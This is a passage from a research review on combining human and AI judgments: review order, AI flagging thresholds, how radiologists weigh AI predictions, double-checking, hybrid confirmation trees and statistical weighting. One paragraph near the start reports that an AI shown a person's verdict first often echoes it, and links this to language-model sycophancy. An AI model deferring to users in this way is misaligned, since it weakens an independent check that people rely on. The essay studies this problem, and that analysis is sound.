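| AI's list contained all the next steps | 52% | 24% |

The difference in the first row, 14 of 29 cases against 1 of 29, is hard to attribute to chance even in so small a sample. However, the analysis was unplanned and relied on another language model, GPT-4o, to decide whether two phrases meant the same thing. It also did not test whether the copied diagnoses were wrong. The AI could list five diagnoses, so it had room to repeat all three of the physician's and add two of its own.

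The larger problem is that the overlap can make the synthesis misleading. A diagnosis labelled as coming from both the physician and the AI looks like the conclusion of two separate analyses, even if the AI took it from the physician's answers. Physicians who become more confident because of such agreement are counting their own opinion twice.

The AI can also become a weaker check if it sees the person's verdict first. In the running example, the AI flags about 13 of the 20 faults the person missed. If it sees the person's "clear" verdict and repeats it 40% of the time, it flags only about 8. Everett and colleagues connect this effect to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Other research has linked sycophancy to training on human approval.

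The trial shows that telling a model to ignore part of its input is an unreliable safeguard. It is safer to give the AI only the case, save its output, and then pass its answers and the person's to a separate step that writes the synthesis. The person can still judge first, because human-first review limits what the person sees and does not require the AI to see the person's verdict.

### What the first reviewer leaves for the second

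When a person works from an AI's output, they have to remove its false alarms and find what it missed, and one of these tasks may be much harder than the other. Developers can change how much of each the person has to do by adjusting how readily the AI flags items.

*Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) studied this choice in video anonymisation. Annotators had to draw a box around every face so that software could blur it. A face missed in a single frame can reveal a person's identity, so misses matter much more than unnecessary boxes. The researchers divided 78 professional annotators into three groups of 26, who worked on the same 24 thirty-second videos. One group had no AI. Another received boxes from a "restrained" AI, which kept only detections with at least 80% confidence. The third received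 boxes from a "zealous" AI, which started from detections with as little as 1% confidence.

The table uses the F1 score, which combines *recall* (the share of real faces that have a box, also called sensitivity) with *precision* (the share of boxes that contain a real face).

| | No AI | Restrained AI | Zealous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the AI alone | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 after human work | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
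| Average hours per video | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The zealous AI had a lower F1 score than the restrained AI when each worked alone, but people who worked with the zealous AI finished 20% sooner, with significantly higher recall and about the same final score. An organisation that tested the two systems only without people would have chosen the wrong one.

This is because the annotation tool makes false boxes quicker to fix than missing faces. An annotator can delete a false box from the whole video with two clicks, but to add a missing face, they have to notice it, draw a box and adjust its position and size over many frames. The zealous AI left people with more boxes to delete and fewer to add. The saving was greatest in videos with several faces and was not significant in those with about one.

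After two to three weeks, the researchers withdrew the AI and gave everyone another 12 videos. Annotators who had worked with the restrained AI were now slower than both other groups, mainly because of the less experienced among them, and had lower recall than those who had worked with the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suggest that these annotators had come to regard the restrained AI's incomplete work as good enough. If so, a first reviewer's typical errors can affect the second reviewer's standards even on cases that only the second reviewer sees.

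The two AIs differed in more than how readily they flagged faces. Both used the same face detector, but different software linked the boxes from frame to frame. The researchers had designed the zealous version's software for human review after watching annotators work, and it removed duplicate boxes and very short sequences that wasted their time. The restrained version used a standard program intended for full automation. Some of the zealous version's advantage may therefore come from removing those boxes and sequences.

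An AI tuned to flag more cases also takes up more of the reviewer's time. Suppose developers retune the AI in the running example so that it misses 5% of faults instead of 15% but falsely flags 20% of sound cases instead of 8%. If the person reviews only the flagged cases and the errors are uncorrelated, the process misses 24 faults instead of 32 and raises 99 false alarms instead of 40. The person also has to review 2,075 cases instead of 877, or about 150 more for each extra fault caught.

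Whether an AI that flags liberally should review first depends on how quickly and reliably a person can dismiss a false flag. Most people can see at a glance that a box marked as a face doesn't contain one. But some of the veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* complained of spending time looking for flagged findings that they eventually decided were not there. When false flags are this hard to dismiss, an AI that flags liberally takes up more of the reviewer's time and creates more opportunities to accept wrong advice, so one that flags sparingly may be the better first reviewer.

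## Keeping the second check from becoming a formality

Changing the order of review, or how readily the AI flags cases, changes what the second reviewer receives but not how well they use it. The ideal second reviewer described earlier examines the whole case and weighs the first verdict according to its reliability. People fall short of this in several ways, which show up differently in the data, and a remedy for one may not fix another.

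### Five ways to fall short

*Anchoring* is a pull towards the first verdict, regardless of how informative that verdict is. A radiologist who would have put the chance of pneumonia at 20% might say 40% after seeing an AI's estimate of 70%. This shift alone doesn't show anchoring, because a good reviewer also moves towards useful advice. To detect anchoring, an organisation has to vary the quality of the advice. If reviewers move as far towards a poor AI's estimates as towards a good one's, they are anchoring.

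Over-reliance and under-reliance are outcomes, and each can have several causes. An organisation can detect both by recording people's verdicts before and after they see the AI's advice and comparing them with the right answers. The same person can show both, for example by accepting the AI's mistakes on hard cases and rejecting its good advice on cases that seem easy.

Correlation neglect means treating overlapping evidence as independent, which makes agreement look too convincing. In the running example, if the person's and the AI's errors were uncorrelated, 63% of the cases they both flag would be real faults. If their misses and their false alarms are each correlated at 0.3, only 25% are, because they often raise the same false alarms. A person who ignores the overlap will be far too confident that these cases are faulty, and the records will show a fault rate well below the person's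 stated confidence.

Finally, people may put in less effort because someone else has checked or will check the case, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Unlike the other problems, it can arise even if the reviewer never sees the other verdict. The obvious signs are shorter reviews and fewer pages opened, but a reviewer can also look at everything without paying attention. A better sign is that second reviewers catch a smaller share of the faults the first reviewer missed than people who believe they are the only reviewer do.

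### How radiologists weigh an AI's predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how radiologists combine an AI's opinion with their own. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the fact-checking experiment described earlier.) The researchers showed 227 radiologists chest X-rays of past patients, either alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. For each possible finding, the AI gave a probability, and the radiologists gave their own and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

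Most of the radiologists (159) each read 60 patients once, 15 under each of the four conditions. Another 33 read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then read the same patients with it. The repeated readings show how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same patient. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the answer key, so "accuracy" means agreement with specialists. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

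The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%, but did not make them more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the answer key by 4%. The radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but they could not combine it well with the AI's predictions.

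The AI did not improve radiologists' performance on average because gains in some cases and losses in others cancelled out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent and worse when its estimate was in the middle of the range. An ideal reviewer might not benefit from an uncertain prediction, but seeing it would not make them less accurate.

#### The two errors

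To explain these losses, the researchers fitted a model of how a radiologist's opinion changes:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds without the AI)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is when the finding is present than when it is absent. An ideal reviewer has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to them.

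The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI much less weight than their own reading. An AI prediction strong enough to multiply the odds by 10 multiplied them by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this *automation neglect*. The radiologists also behaved as if the AI's evidence were independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray. A model with this second error fitted the data significantly better than models in which radiologists allowed for the overlap.

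Automation neglect alone would make the AI less useful but not harmful. A radiologist who weighed their own evidence correctly would adjust their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Ignoring the overlap between their evidence and the AI's can lead them to adjust it in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates the probability at 40%, while the AI estimates 30% from the same image. Because 30% is above 10%, the radiologist treats it as further evidence for the finding and raises their own estimate. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow, and the AI's lower figure is probably a reason to lower the estimate. In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates where an ideal reviewer would have lowered them.

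The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap led the radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, the AI increased the average distance from the answer key by 0.042, compared with an overall average distance of 0.22. In another 25.1%, ignoring the overlap led in the right direction without overshooting, and the distance fell by 0.095. In the other 52.4%, it led in the right direction but overstated the evidence, and the distance rose by 0.032. Averaged across all readings, these changes roughly cancel out.

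The evidence for the average gain or loss is stronger than the evidence for the explanation, because the researchers had not registered their comparison of models in advance. Results also varied among radiologists, and 48% of them improved with the AI. The AI was an academic system from 2019 that used only the image, so a stronger one could give different results. But with this system, the best policy for airspace opacity was to send most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction.

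#### The same symptom with another cause

In the fact-checking experiment, people also overruled an AI that was usually right, but mainly because they overrated their own evidence. Moehring told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that radiologists spend so much time judging X-rays that they learn how far to trust their own reading, yet they still give the AI's too little weight. Fact-checkers might benefit most from learning how often they are wrong, and radiologists from learning how often the AI is right. Records of overruled advice would look similar in both cases, so an organisation also needs to compare people's confidence with their accuracy when they work alone.

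### The average result across experiments

The radiologists did not gain from the AI, which is worse than the typical result. They also fell short of the best possible combination, but that is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used an automated system of AI agents to find papers and extract their results. It examined experiments on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses differences in standard deviations, so +0.5 means that people with AI scored half a standard deviation higher than the comparison.

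| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

On average, people did better with AI help, but the organisation would have done better still by using the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. This baseline is slightly too high, because the better of two noisy scores tends to overstate true ability, but that is unlikely to explain the whole loss.

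The average in the 2024 analysis matters less than whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People classifying birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was below the AI's own score.

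Tasks that involved choosing among fixed options, as most review does, showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks that involved creating content showed a gain of 0.19 that could be due to chance. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison. In the 2026 analysis, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, and dividing the work into subtasks was associated with better results on both comparisons. The experiments varied in many other ways, so these associations cannot establish what caused the better results. The automated extraction could also contain errors, since the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

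#### Whether people had a chance to learn

Most of these experiments gave people little opportunity to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis. The typical study had one session of 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

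When people received explanations without this feedback, the combination performed worse than the better of the two by 0.31. When they received both, it performed better by 0.30, although the 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Only 24 results combined explanations with feedback, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally. The finding suggests that explanations may be of little use until people can find out which ones accompany wrong answers. A short experiment may therefore underestimate what experienced staff can achieve with an AI, provided their work gives them prompt and accurate feedback.

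### Less effort after someone else has checked

Hospitals have long used second checks by people, particularly for high-risk medicines, and their experience shows that these checks can easily become a formality. In an independent double-check, the second nurse works out the patient, drug and dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a "primed" check, the second nurse hears the answer first, as when the first nurse holds out a syringe and asks, "This is five milligrams, isn't it?" *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, notes that a record of a completed check does not show which kind took place. The reasons it lists for nurses not following the procedure include interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and the belief that a check is unnecessary.

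In a 2025 simulation of giving opioids, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the median participant completed only one of the seven parts of the double-check. About half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other single part. There is also little firm evidence that double-checking prevents errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to lower error rates than a single check. Most of the studies in that review neither defined independent checking nor measured how often staff did it, so they cannot show whether double-checking was ineffective or staff did not do it properly.

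#### Inspecting boards after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) tested whether people loaf when they think a robot has already checked the work. Forty-two students searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. The others saw red marks around defects and believed that a robotic arm in the same room had found them, though the researchers had prepared the marks themselves. The marks showed every defect in the first three quarters of the task but left out five in the last quarter.

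People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, a miss rate of 15%, while people working after the robot found 3.3, a miss rate of 34%. If the person's miss rate in the running example also doubled after an AI check, and the person's errors were uncorrelated with the AI's, the number of faults that both missed would rise from three to six.

The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the software recorded where they looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board, took about the same time, and said that they had worked hard and felt responsible. Cymek and colleagues think that those who followed the robot still looked over the boards but paid less attention to what they saw. An organisation that monitored only review times, or asked its staff, would not have noticed any difference between the groups.

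The evidence for this is limited. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. The result also rests on five defects per person. People tend to miss things that they rarely find, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Those who worked alone had found defects throughout the task, whereas the others had gone through 240 images in which the robot had missed no defects. This could have made them less alert even if they never thought of the robot as a colleague.

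The distinction affects the remedy, because reminding reviewers of their responsibility will not make faults more common. A good first reviewer makes faults rarer for the second. In the running example, one case in 100 is faulty at the start, but only one in 608 of the cases the AI clears is faulty. Airport security services counter the effect by adding fake threats to some X-ray images of baggage, so that screeners see threats more often.

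#### When less effort does no harm

In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) compared pairs of human inspectors with people working alone. The task was to find a rare letter hidden in images that resembled mammograms. In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see the first one's marks. Neither inspector searched less than people working alone, even though the instructions said that only the pair's joint result would count. Individuals found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, compared with the 64% (1 − 0.60²) expected from two such individuals with uncorrelated errors.

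In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks and spent significantly less time on each image. But they found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms, and the pairs still did better than people working alone. Spending less time can therefore be a sensible response to useful information.

The danger is greater when the first reviewer seems almost perfect. Cymek describes an earlier experiment in which second checkers who saw a highly reliable partner's ratings of chemical products checked much less and so caught fewer faulty products. In another experiment, people checking a document missed more errors when a reliable colleague had checked it first, but not when a less reliable one had. If people respond to AI reviewers the same way, second checks may weaken as the AI improves.

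### What the remedies do and cost

In the experiments on order, people who recorded their own judgment before seeing the AI's over-relied on the AI less, but sometimes under-relied on it. This approach also requires the person to work through the whole case without help, and it does not teach anyone to combine two opinions. Agarwal and colleagues estimated both of the radiologists' errors from those who had read the same patients with and without the AI, including the 35 who always read without it first.

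If the AI gives the reviewer evidence without a verdict, the reviewer has no verdict to anchor on. This was the only kind of help that clearly worked in the Google DeepMind study, and it stopped working once raters had more practice. Evidence can also steer the reviewer, because an AI that quotes only the passages supporting its conclusion reveals most of that conclusion.

Giving each reviewer separate responsibility is a remedy for loafing. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment with 32 teams in which diffusion of responsibility helped explain why members of larger and more dispersed teams loafed more. An organisation could record each person's catches and misses separately, or make one person answerable for a particular part of the case. None of the experiments here tested this with an AI as the first reviewer, and the people who checked after the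 robot missed more defects even though they said they felt responsible. Individual records might also encourage reviewers to flag cases defensively, since a miss is usually easier to blame on someone than a false alarm.

Simple incentives and instruction may not be enough to correct how people weigh advice. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists a bonus for accuracy, but it made no significant difference. All the radiologists had received written and video training, 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, and questions to check their understanding. Feedback on each case is more promising but harder to provide, because someone has to establish the right answer, which in medicine may take months. Moehring suggests instead training the AI to concentrate on information that people are not already using. The AI's information would then overlap less with theirs, and ignoring the overlap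 would do less damage, but this too needs testing.

Some forensic laboratories go further and control the order in which an examiner receives information, a procedure known as *linear sequential unmasking*. A fingerprint examiner analyses the print from the crime scene and records its features before seeing the suspect's print, then records any change to the original analysis. The laboratory withholds information that the comparison does not require, such as a confession. In human–AI review, a person could similarly record a judgment of the case, then see the evidence the AI had selected, and see its verdict last. The records would show which step changed the person's mind.

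The experiments described here tested only parts of this sequence, so its benefit for human–AI review is unknown. Each stage takes time, and someone other than the reviewer has to decide what to release and when. Hiding too much can also make the review worse. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the clinical history improved accuracy and the AI's predictions did not, even though a doctor's notes might bias a radiologist towards one diagnosis. A sensible rule would be to release facts about the case early and other reviewers' conclusions late, although a doctor's note often contains both.

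## Reviewing independently and settling disagreements

Even people who see the AI's verdict only at the end of their review have to decide whether to trust it, and most of the experiments described so far found that people do this poorly. A process can spare reviewers this decision by keeping their judgment separate from the AI's and bringing in someone else when the two conflict.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

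In a *hybrid confirmation tree*, a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their verdict is final. If they disagree, a second person makes the final decision. At least one person therefore agrees with every final decision, which helps where the law or the public expects a human to be accountable.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared this design with AI-as-advisor, where one person sees the AI's recommendation and decides. Let H be the accuracy of each person and A the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that their errors are uncorrelated. The tree reaches the right verdict if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person is right too:

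tree accuracy = HA + H(1 − A)H + (1 − H)AH

For AI-as-advisor, r and w are again the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice that contradicts their own verdict. If people never abandon a verdict that the AI supports, then

advisor accuracy = HA + H(1 − A)(1 − w) + (1 − H)Ar

The designs differ only in how they settle disagreements. The tree needs a second person who judges cases well, while AI-as-advisor needs a person who judges advice well. If the person and the AI are equally accurate, advice does better only when r − w is greater than 2H − 1, where r and w are the rates at which people follow right and wrong advice and H is the person's accuracy. At 80% accuracy, the gap between the two rates must be more than 60 percentage points.

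### Ten datasets reanalysed

Berger and colleagues simulated the tree using more than 41,000 judgments that other researchers had already collected from 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, classifying growths in colonoscopy videos, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

For each case, the researchers paired the AI's verdict with those of every possible ordered pair of people who had judged the case without AI. They compared the first person's verdict with the AI's and used the second person's to break any tie. They then compared this method's average accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

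The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), although the intervals for four individual datasets included zero.

The simulated tie-breakers did not know that anyone had disagreed about a case. Real ones would know, and would see only disputed cases, which could make them more careful or more hesitant. They might also read the two opinions first, or discuss the case with the first reviewer, as some breast screening services do. The simulation can't show how any of this would affect their accuracy.

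The AI systems were also old. The most recent was ChatGPT 3.5, and most gave only a label or a score. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians revised their answers fairly often after reading a language model's reasoning, so advice from a current system might compare better with the tree.

#### Advice with explanations

The researchers also compared the tree with advice that came with an explanation, using 16 experimental conditions from four of the datasets and another 50,390 decisions. By their criterion, the tree did better in 11 conditions, about equally well in two and worse in three.

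This count overstates how well the tree did. In the three largest of the 11 wins, people saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's verdict. Among the other eight, the 95% interval excluded zero only for dermatologists judging skin lesions, where the tree gained about three points.

All three losses came from the hotel reviews, where people working alone were right 51% of the time, close to chance, and the AI was right 87% of the time. The tree lost by 6 points to people who saw the AI's verdict and its accuracy, by 4 to people who also saw a heatmap of influential words, and by 1 to people who saw example reviews instead of the heatmap. With these accuracies, the formula gives the tree only 69%, because a tie-breaker who is guessing often rejects the AI's correct answers. Anyone who accepted all the AI's advice would have scored 87%.

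### What happens when the person and the AI disagree

The published averages show where the tree's advantage comes from. The AI was right on 77% of cases. The first person disagreed with the AI on 21% of all cases when it was right and on 13% when it was wrong. Both were therefore right on 56% of cases and wrong on 10%.

| First person and AI | Share of cases | Tree is right | Advised person is right |
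|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Only the AI right | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| Only the person right | 13% | 47% | 80% |
| Both wrong | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All cases | 100% | 77.0% | 73.5% |

The tree's total is 56 + 0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13 = 77.0, and the total for advice is 56 + 0.34 × 21 + 0.80 × 13 = 73.5. This 3.5-point gap is smaller than the pooled gap of 4.45 points because the inputs are rounded averages from a separate statistical model.

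Advised people mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. This protected them from wrong advice but more often left them with a wrong answer, because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. The tie-breakers had not answered beforehand, so they had no answer of their own to defend.

#### Reluctance and poor discrimination

Advised people can go wrong by failing to tell good advice from bad or by accepting too little of it overall. Berger and colleagues separate these problems with signal detection theory, treating right advice as a signal for the person to detect:

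d′ = z(r) − z(w)

c = −½[z(r) + z(w)]

Here z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling right advice from wrong, and a positive c means they tend to reject advice whether it is right or wrong. With r at 34% and w at 20%, d′ is about 0.43, which is poor, and c is about 0.63, which is a strong tendency to reject.

Reducing this reluctance would help even if people became no better at recognising good advice. If they followed 90% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, d′ would barely change but accuracy would rise to 77.5%, slightly above the tree's. But they would agree with the AI nearly all the time and add little as a check on it. Reluctance may have fallen in this way with the hotel reviews, where the tree beat plain advice by 6.6 points but lost to advice that stated the AI's accuracy, probably because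 people accepted more of that advice.

The model correctly predicted which design would win in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is a fairly easy test, since the researchers estimated r and w from the same decisions whose accuracy they then predicted.

### The AI's own mistakes

An organisation that uses people to catch an AI's mistakes may care more about accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong than about overall accuracy. On those cases, Berger and colleagues estimate that the tree was about 12 points less accurate than people advised by the AI and 17 points less accurate than people working alone.

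In every 100 cases, the AI makes about 23 mistakes. The first person makes the same mistake on 10 of them, and the tree accepts those verdicts immediately. Tie-breakers reject the AI's verdict on only about 6 of the other 13, so about 17 of its mistakes survive. With advice, about 13 survive. (These averages imply a gap of 19 points between the designs when the AI is wrong, larger than the published estimate, so the size of the tree's disadvantage is less certain than its existence.)

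The tie-breakers' 47% shows the effect of correlated errors. The formula assumes that the second person is equally accurate on every kind of dispute, but when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the AI slightly more often than not. The AI's mistakes apparently tended to be on cases that people also found hard.

Per 100 cases, the tree corrects about 7.8 more of the first person's mistakes than advice does, but it also lets through about 4.3 more of the AI's mistakes. On these figures, advice is the better design if an AI mistake does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a person's. AI mistakes could easily be that much more harmful when developers use the verdicts to train a model, because the model may learn them.

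The tree also has no step for re-examining the 10 cases on which the first person and the AI are both wrong. Only 56 of the 66 agreed verdicts, or 85%, are right, so agreement is reassuring but far from conclusive. A better tie-breaker would not help, because these cases never reach one. To catch these errors, the organisation would have to audit a sample of agreed cases. If it sent that sample to the tie-breakers, mixed in with the disputed cases, they could also no longer assume that every case they see is disputed.

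### The extra human labour

AI-as-advisor uses one person per case. In the simulations, the tree needed a tie-breaker on 20% of the expert colonoscopists' cases and 49% of the hotel reviews. The average across the ten datasets was about a third, so the tree used roughly four human judgments for every three under AI-as-advisor. Some of the tree's advantage may therefore come from the extra person rather than from keeping the judgments independent.

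A comparison at equal labour would give both designs the same number of hours. Counting people is only a rough substitute for counting hours, because disputed cases probably take longer than average and advice can save time, as it did for the law students who reviewed debt cases. The advised group could use the additional hours to spend longer on each case or to get a second opinion on some.

Suppose the first person records a verdict, then sees the AI's, and a second person steps in only if the first still disagrees. On the averages above, the first person would accept the AI's verdict in about 10 of the 34 disputes, leaving 24 for the second person. If the second person did as well on these as the tie-breakers in the table, overall accuracy would be 77.9%, compared with the tree's 77.0%, with fewer tie-breaks. But this process would correct only about 5 of the AI's 23 mistakes. The 24 remaining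 disputes might also be harder than the 10 already settled, in which case 77.9% is too high. Berger and colleagues did not compare processes at equal labour, so it is unclear how much independence itself contributes.

Organisations can limit the cost by reserving their best reviewers for disputes. In five datasets, the same people had judged cases with and without advice, so the researchers could sort them into thirds by their unaided accuracy. When the tie-breaker came from the top third, the tree beat advice by 17 points if the first reviewer was from the bottom third and by 5.6 points if both were from the top third. When the tie-breaker came from the bottom third, the tree did 1 to 3.3 points worse than advice. This comparison also favours the tree, since the advised reviewers had no expert to consult.

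### When the tree beats a vote or the AI alone

The formula for the tree's accuracy simplifies to

H² + 2H(1 − H)A

The first term covers cases where both people are right, and the second covers cases where they would disagree and the AI is right. The tree therefore gives the same verdicts as a majority vote of two people and an AI, but skips the second person when their vote can't change the result.

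If a third person takes the AI's place, the formula becomes H² + 2H(1 − H)H. The tree is therefore more accurate than a three-person vote whenever the AI is more accurate than a person. It beats the AI alone if

A < H² / (H² + (1 − H)²)

With people who are 80% accurate, the right-hand side is 94%, so the tree beats both the vote and the AI when the AI's accuracy is between 80% and 94%. With people who are 60% accurate, the tree beats both only when the AI's accuracy is between 60% and 69%.

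The tree also needs less labour than the vote, which always uses at least two people. If the people and the AI are all 80% accurate, both designs are right 89.6% of the time, but the tree uses an average of 1.32 human judgments per case, compared with 2.32 for the vote.

#### The effect of correlation

These ranges shrink when errors are correlated. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, the companion paper from February 2026, Berger and colleagues model this by having the AI and the second person each copy the first person's verdict with some probability. If both correlations are high, no level of AI accuracy lets the tree beat both the vote and the AI alone. If people's verdicts correlate much more with one another than with the AI's, the tree can beat the vote even when the AI is slightly less accurate than a person, because a third person would mostly repeat the first two people's verdicts.

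The running example shows the size of the effect. The correlated rows below use the same copying structure. The first person's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the AI's and an assumed correlation of 0.5 with each of the other people's. All the people have the same error rates.

| Process | Faults missed (of 100) | False alarms (of 9,900) | Human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 20 | 495 | 10,000 |
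| AI alone | 15 | 792 | 0 |
| Tree, uncorrelated errors | 9 | 100 | 11,240 |
| Three-person vote, uncorrelated errors | 10 | 72 | 20,970 |
| Tree, correlated errors | 16 | 377 | 10,880 |
| Three-person vote, correlated errors | 18 | 389 | 20,490 |

When errors are uncorrelated, the tree has fewer misses and fewer false alarms than either the person or the AI alone. When errors are correlated, it misses slightly more faults than the AI alone but raises fewer than half as many false alarms. In both cases it performs about as well as the three-person vote with roughly half the human work.

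An organisation can also shift the balance between misses and false alarms by changing how readily the AI flags cases, and a vote among people has no comparable control. If the AI flagged every case, the tree would flag any case that either person flagged, and if the AI flagged none, the tree would flag only the cases that both people flagged.

#### Results from six datasets

The companion paper compared the tree with the vote on six datasets covering skin cancer, deepfakes, rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. The researchers chose the AI's threshold to suit the tree, but the results were similar when they chose it using one part of the data and tested it on another.

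In all six datasets, however, the AI alone was more accurate than the tree. Across the ten datasets of the later paper, both averaged about 77%. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* explains that an improvement over unaided people can be a weak result, because if the AI is more accurate than they are, they could improve just by always following its advice, which raises the question of why they are involved. Where the AI alone is more accurate, an organisation would need another reason to use the tree, such as accountability or the fear that the AI will fail on cases unlike those in the test.

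### Weighting the judgments

The tree gives each verdict one vote. Statistical methods can instead give more weight to the more reliable or more confident reviewer, but they need past cases with known answers to set the weights.

*Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration* (Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, 2021) combines the AI's probability with a person's plain verdict. In the running example, the person flags 80% of faulty cases and 5% of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.80/0.05, or 16. Clearing the case multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. If the AI puts the chance of a fault at 10%, the combined estimate is 64% if the person flags the case and 2.3% if they clear it.

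In Kerrigan and colleagues' image experiments, the combination of person and model was consistently more accurate than either alone, and ten labelled cases were enough to estimate its parameters well. Far more labelled cases are needed when faults are rare, because if 1% of cases are faulty, ten random cases will contain no fault about 90% of the time.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) points out that this method also assumes the person's verdict is independent of the AI's prediction. If both rely on the same evidence, the method can therefore count it twice, as the radiologists did.

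#### Estimating the overlap

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues built a model that estimates the correlation from past cases and allows for it. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. They also tested five image classifiers on the same task.

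The underlying confidence scores of a person and a classifier had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. Adding a classifier to a person could therefore help more than adding a second person, even if the classifier was less accurate. But a person and a classifier outperformed both two people and two classifiers only when they were fairly close in accuracy.

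Confidence ratings clearly improved accuracy. On the most distorted images, the full model was 74.8% accurate, compared with 63.6% for a version without confidence scores or corrections for each reviewer's typical errors. The classifier's confidence contributed most, but the simple three-level human rating also helped. If each reviewer gives only a yes-or-no verdict, weighting can only follow the more reliable reviewer, flag an item when either reviewer does, or flag it only when both do.

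The confidence scores must also separate right answers from wrong ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) distinguishes this from calibration. An AI that is right on 80% of cases and reports 80% confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help reviewers decide which verdicts to overrule.

#### Weighted diagnoses

Combining judgments works better on open-ended tasks than on yes-or-no review, because open-ended tasks have many possible wrong answers. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) pooled ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians and five language models on 2,133 written cases. For each list it appeared on, a diagnosis scored the source's weight divided by its position, and the diagnosis with the highest total ranked first. They set the weights using a fifth of the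 cases and tested them on the rest. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one, because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

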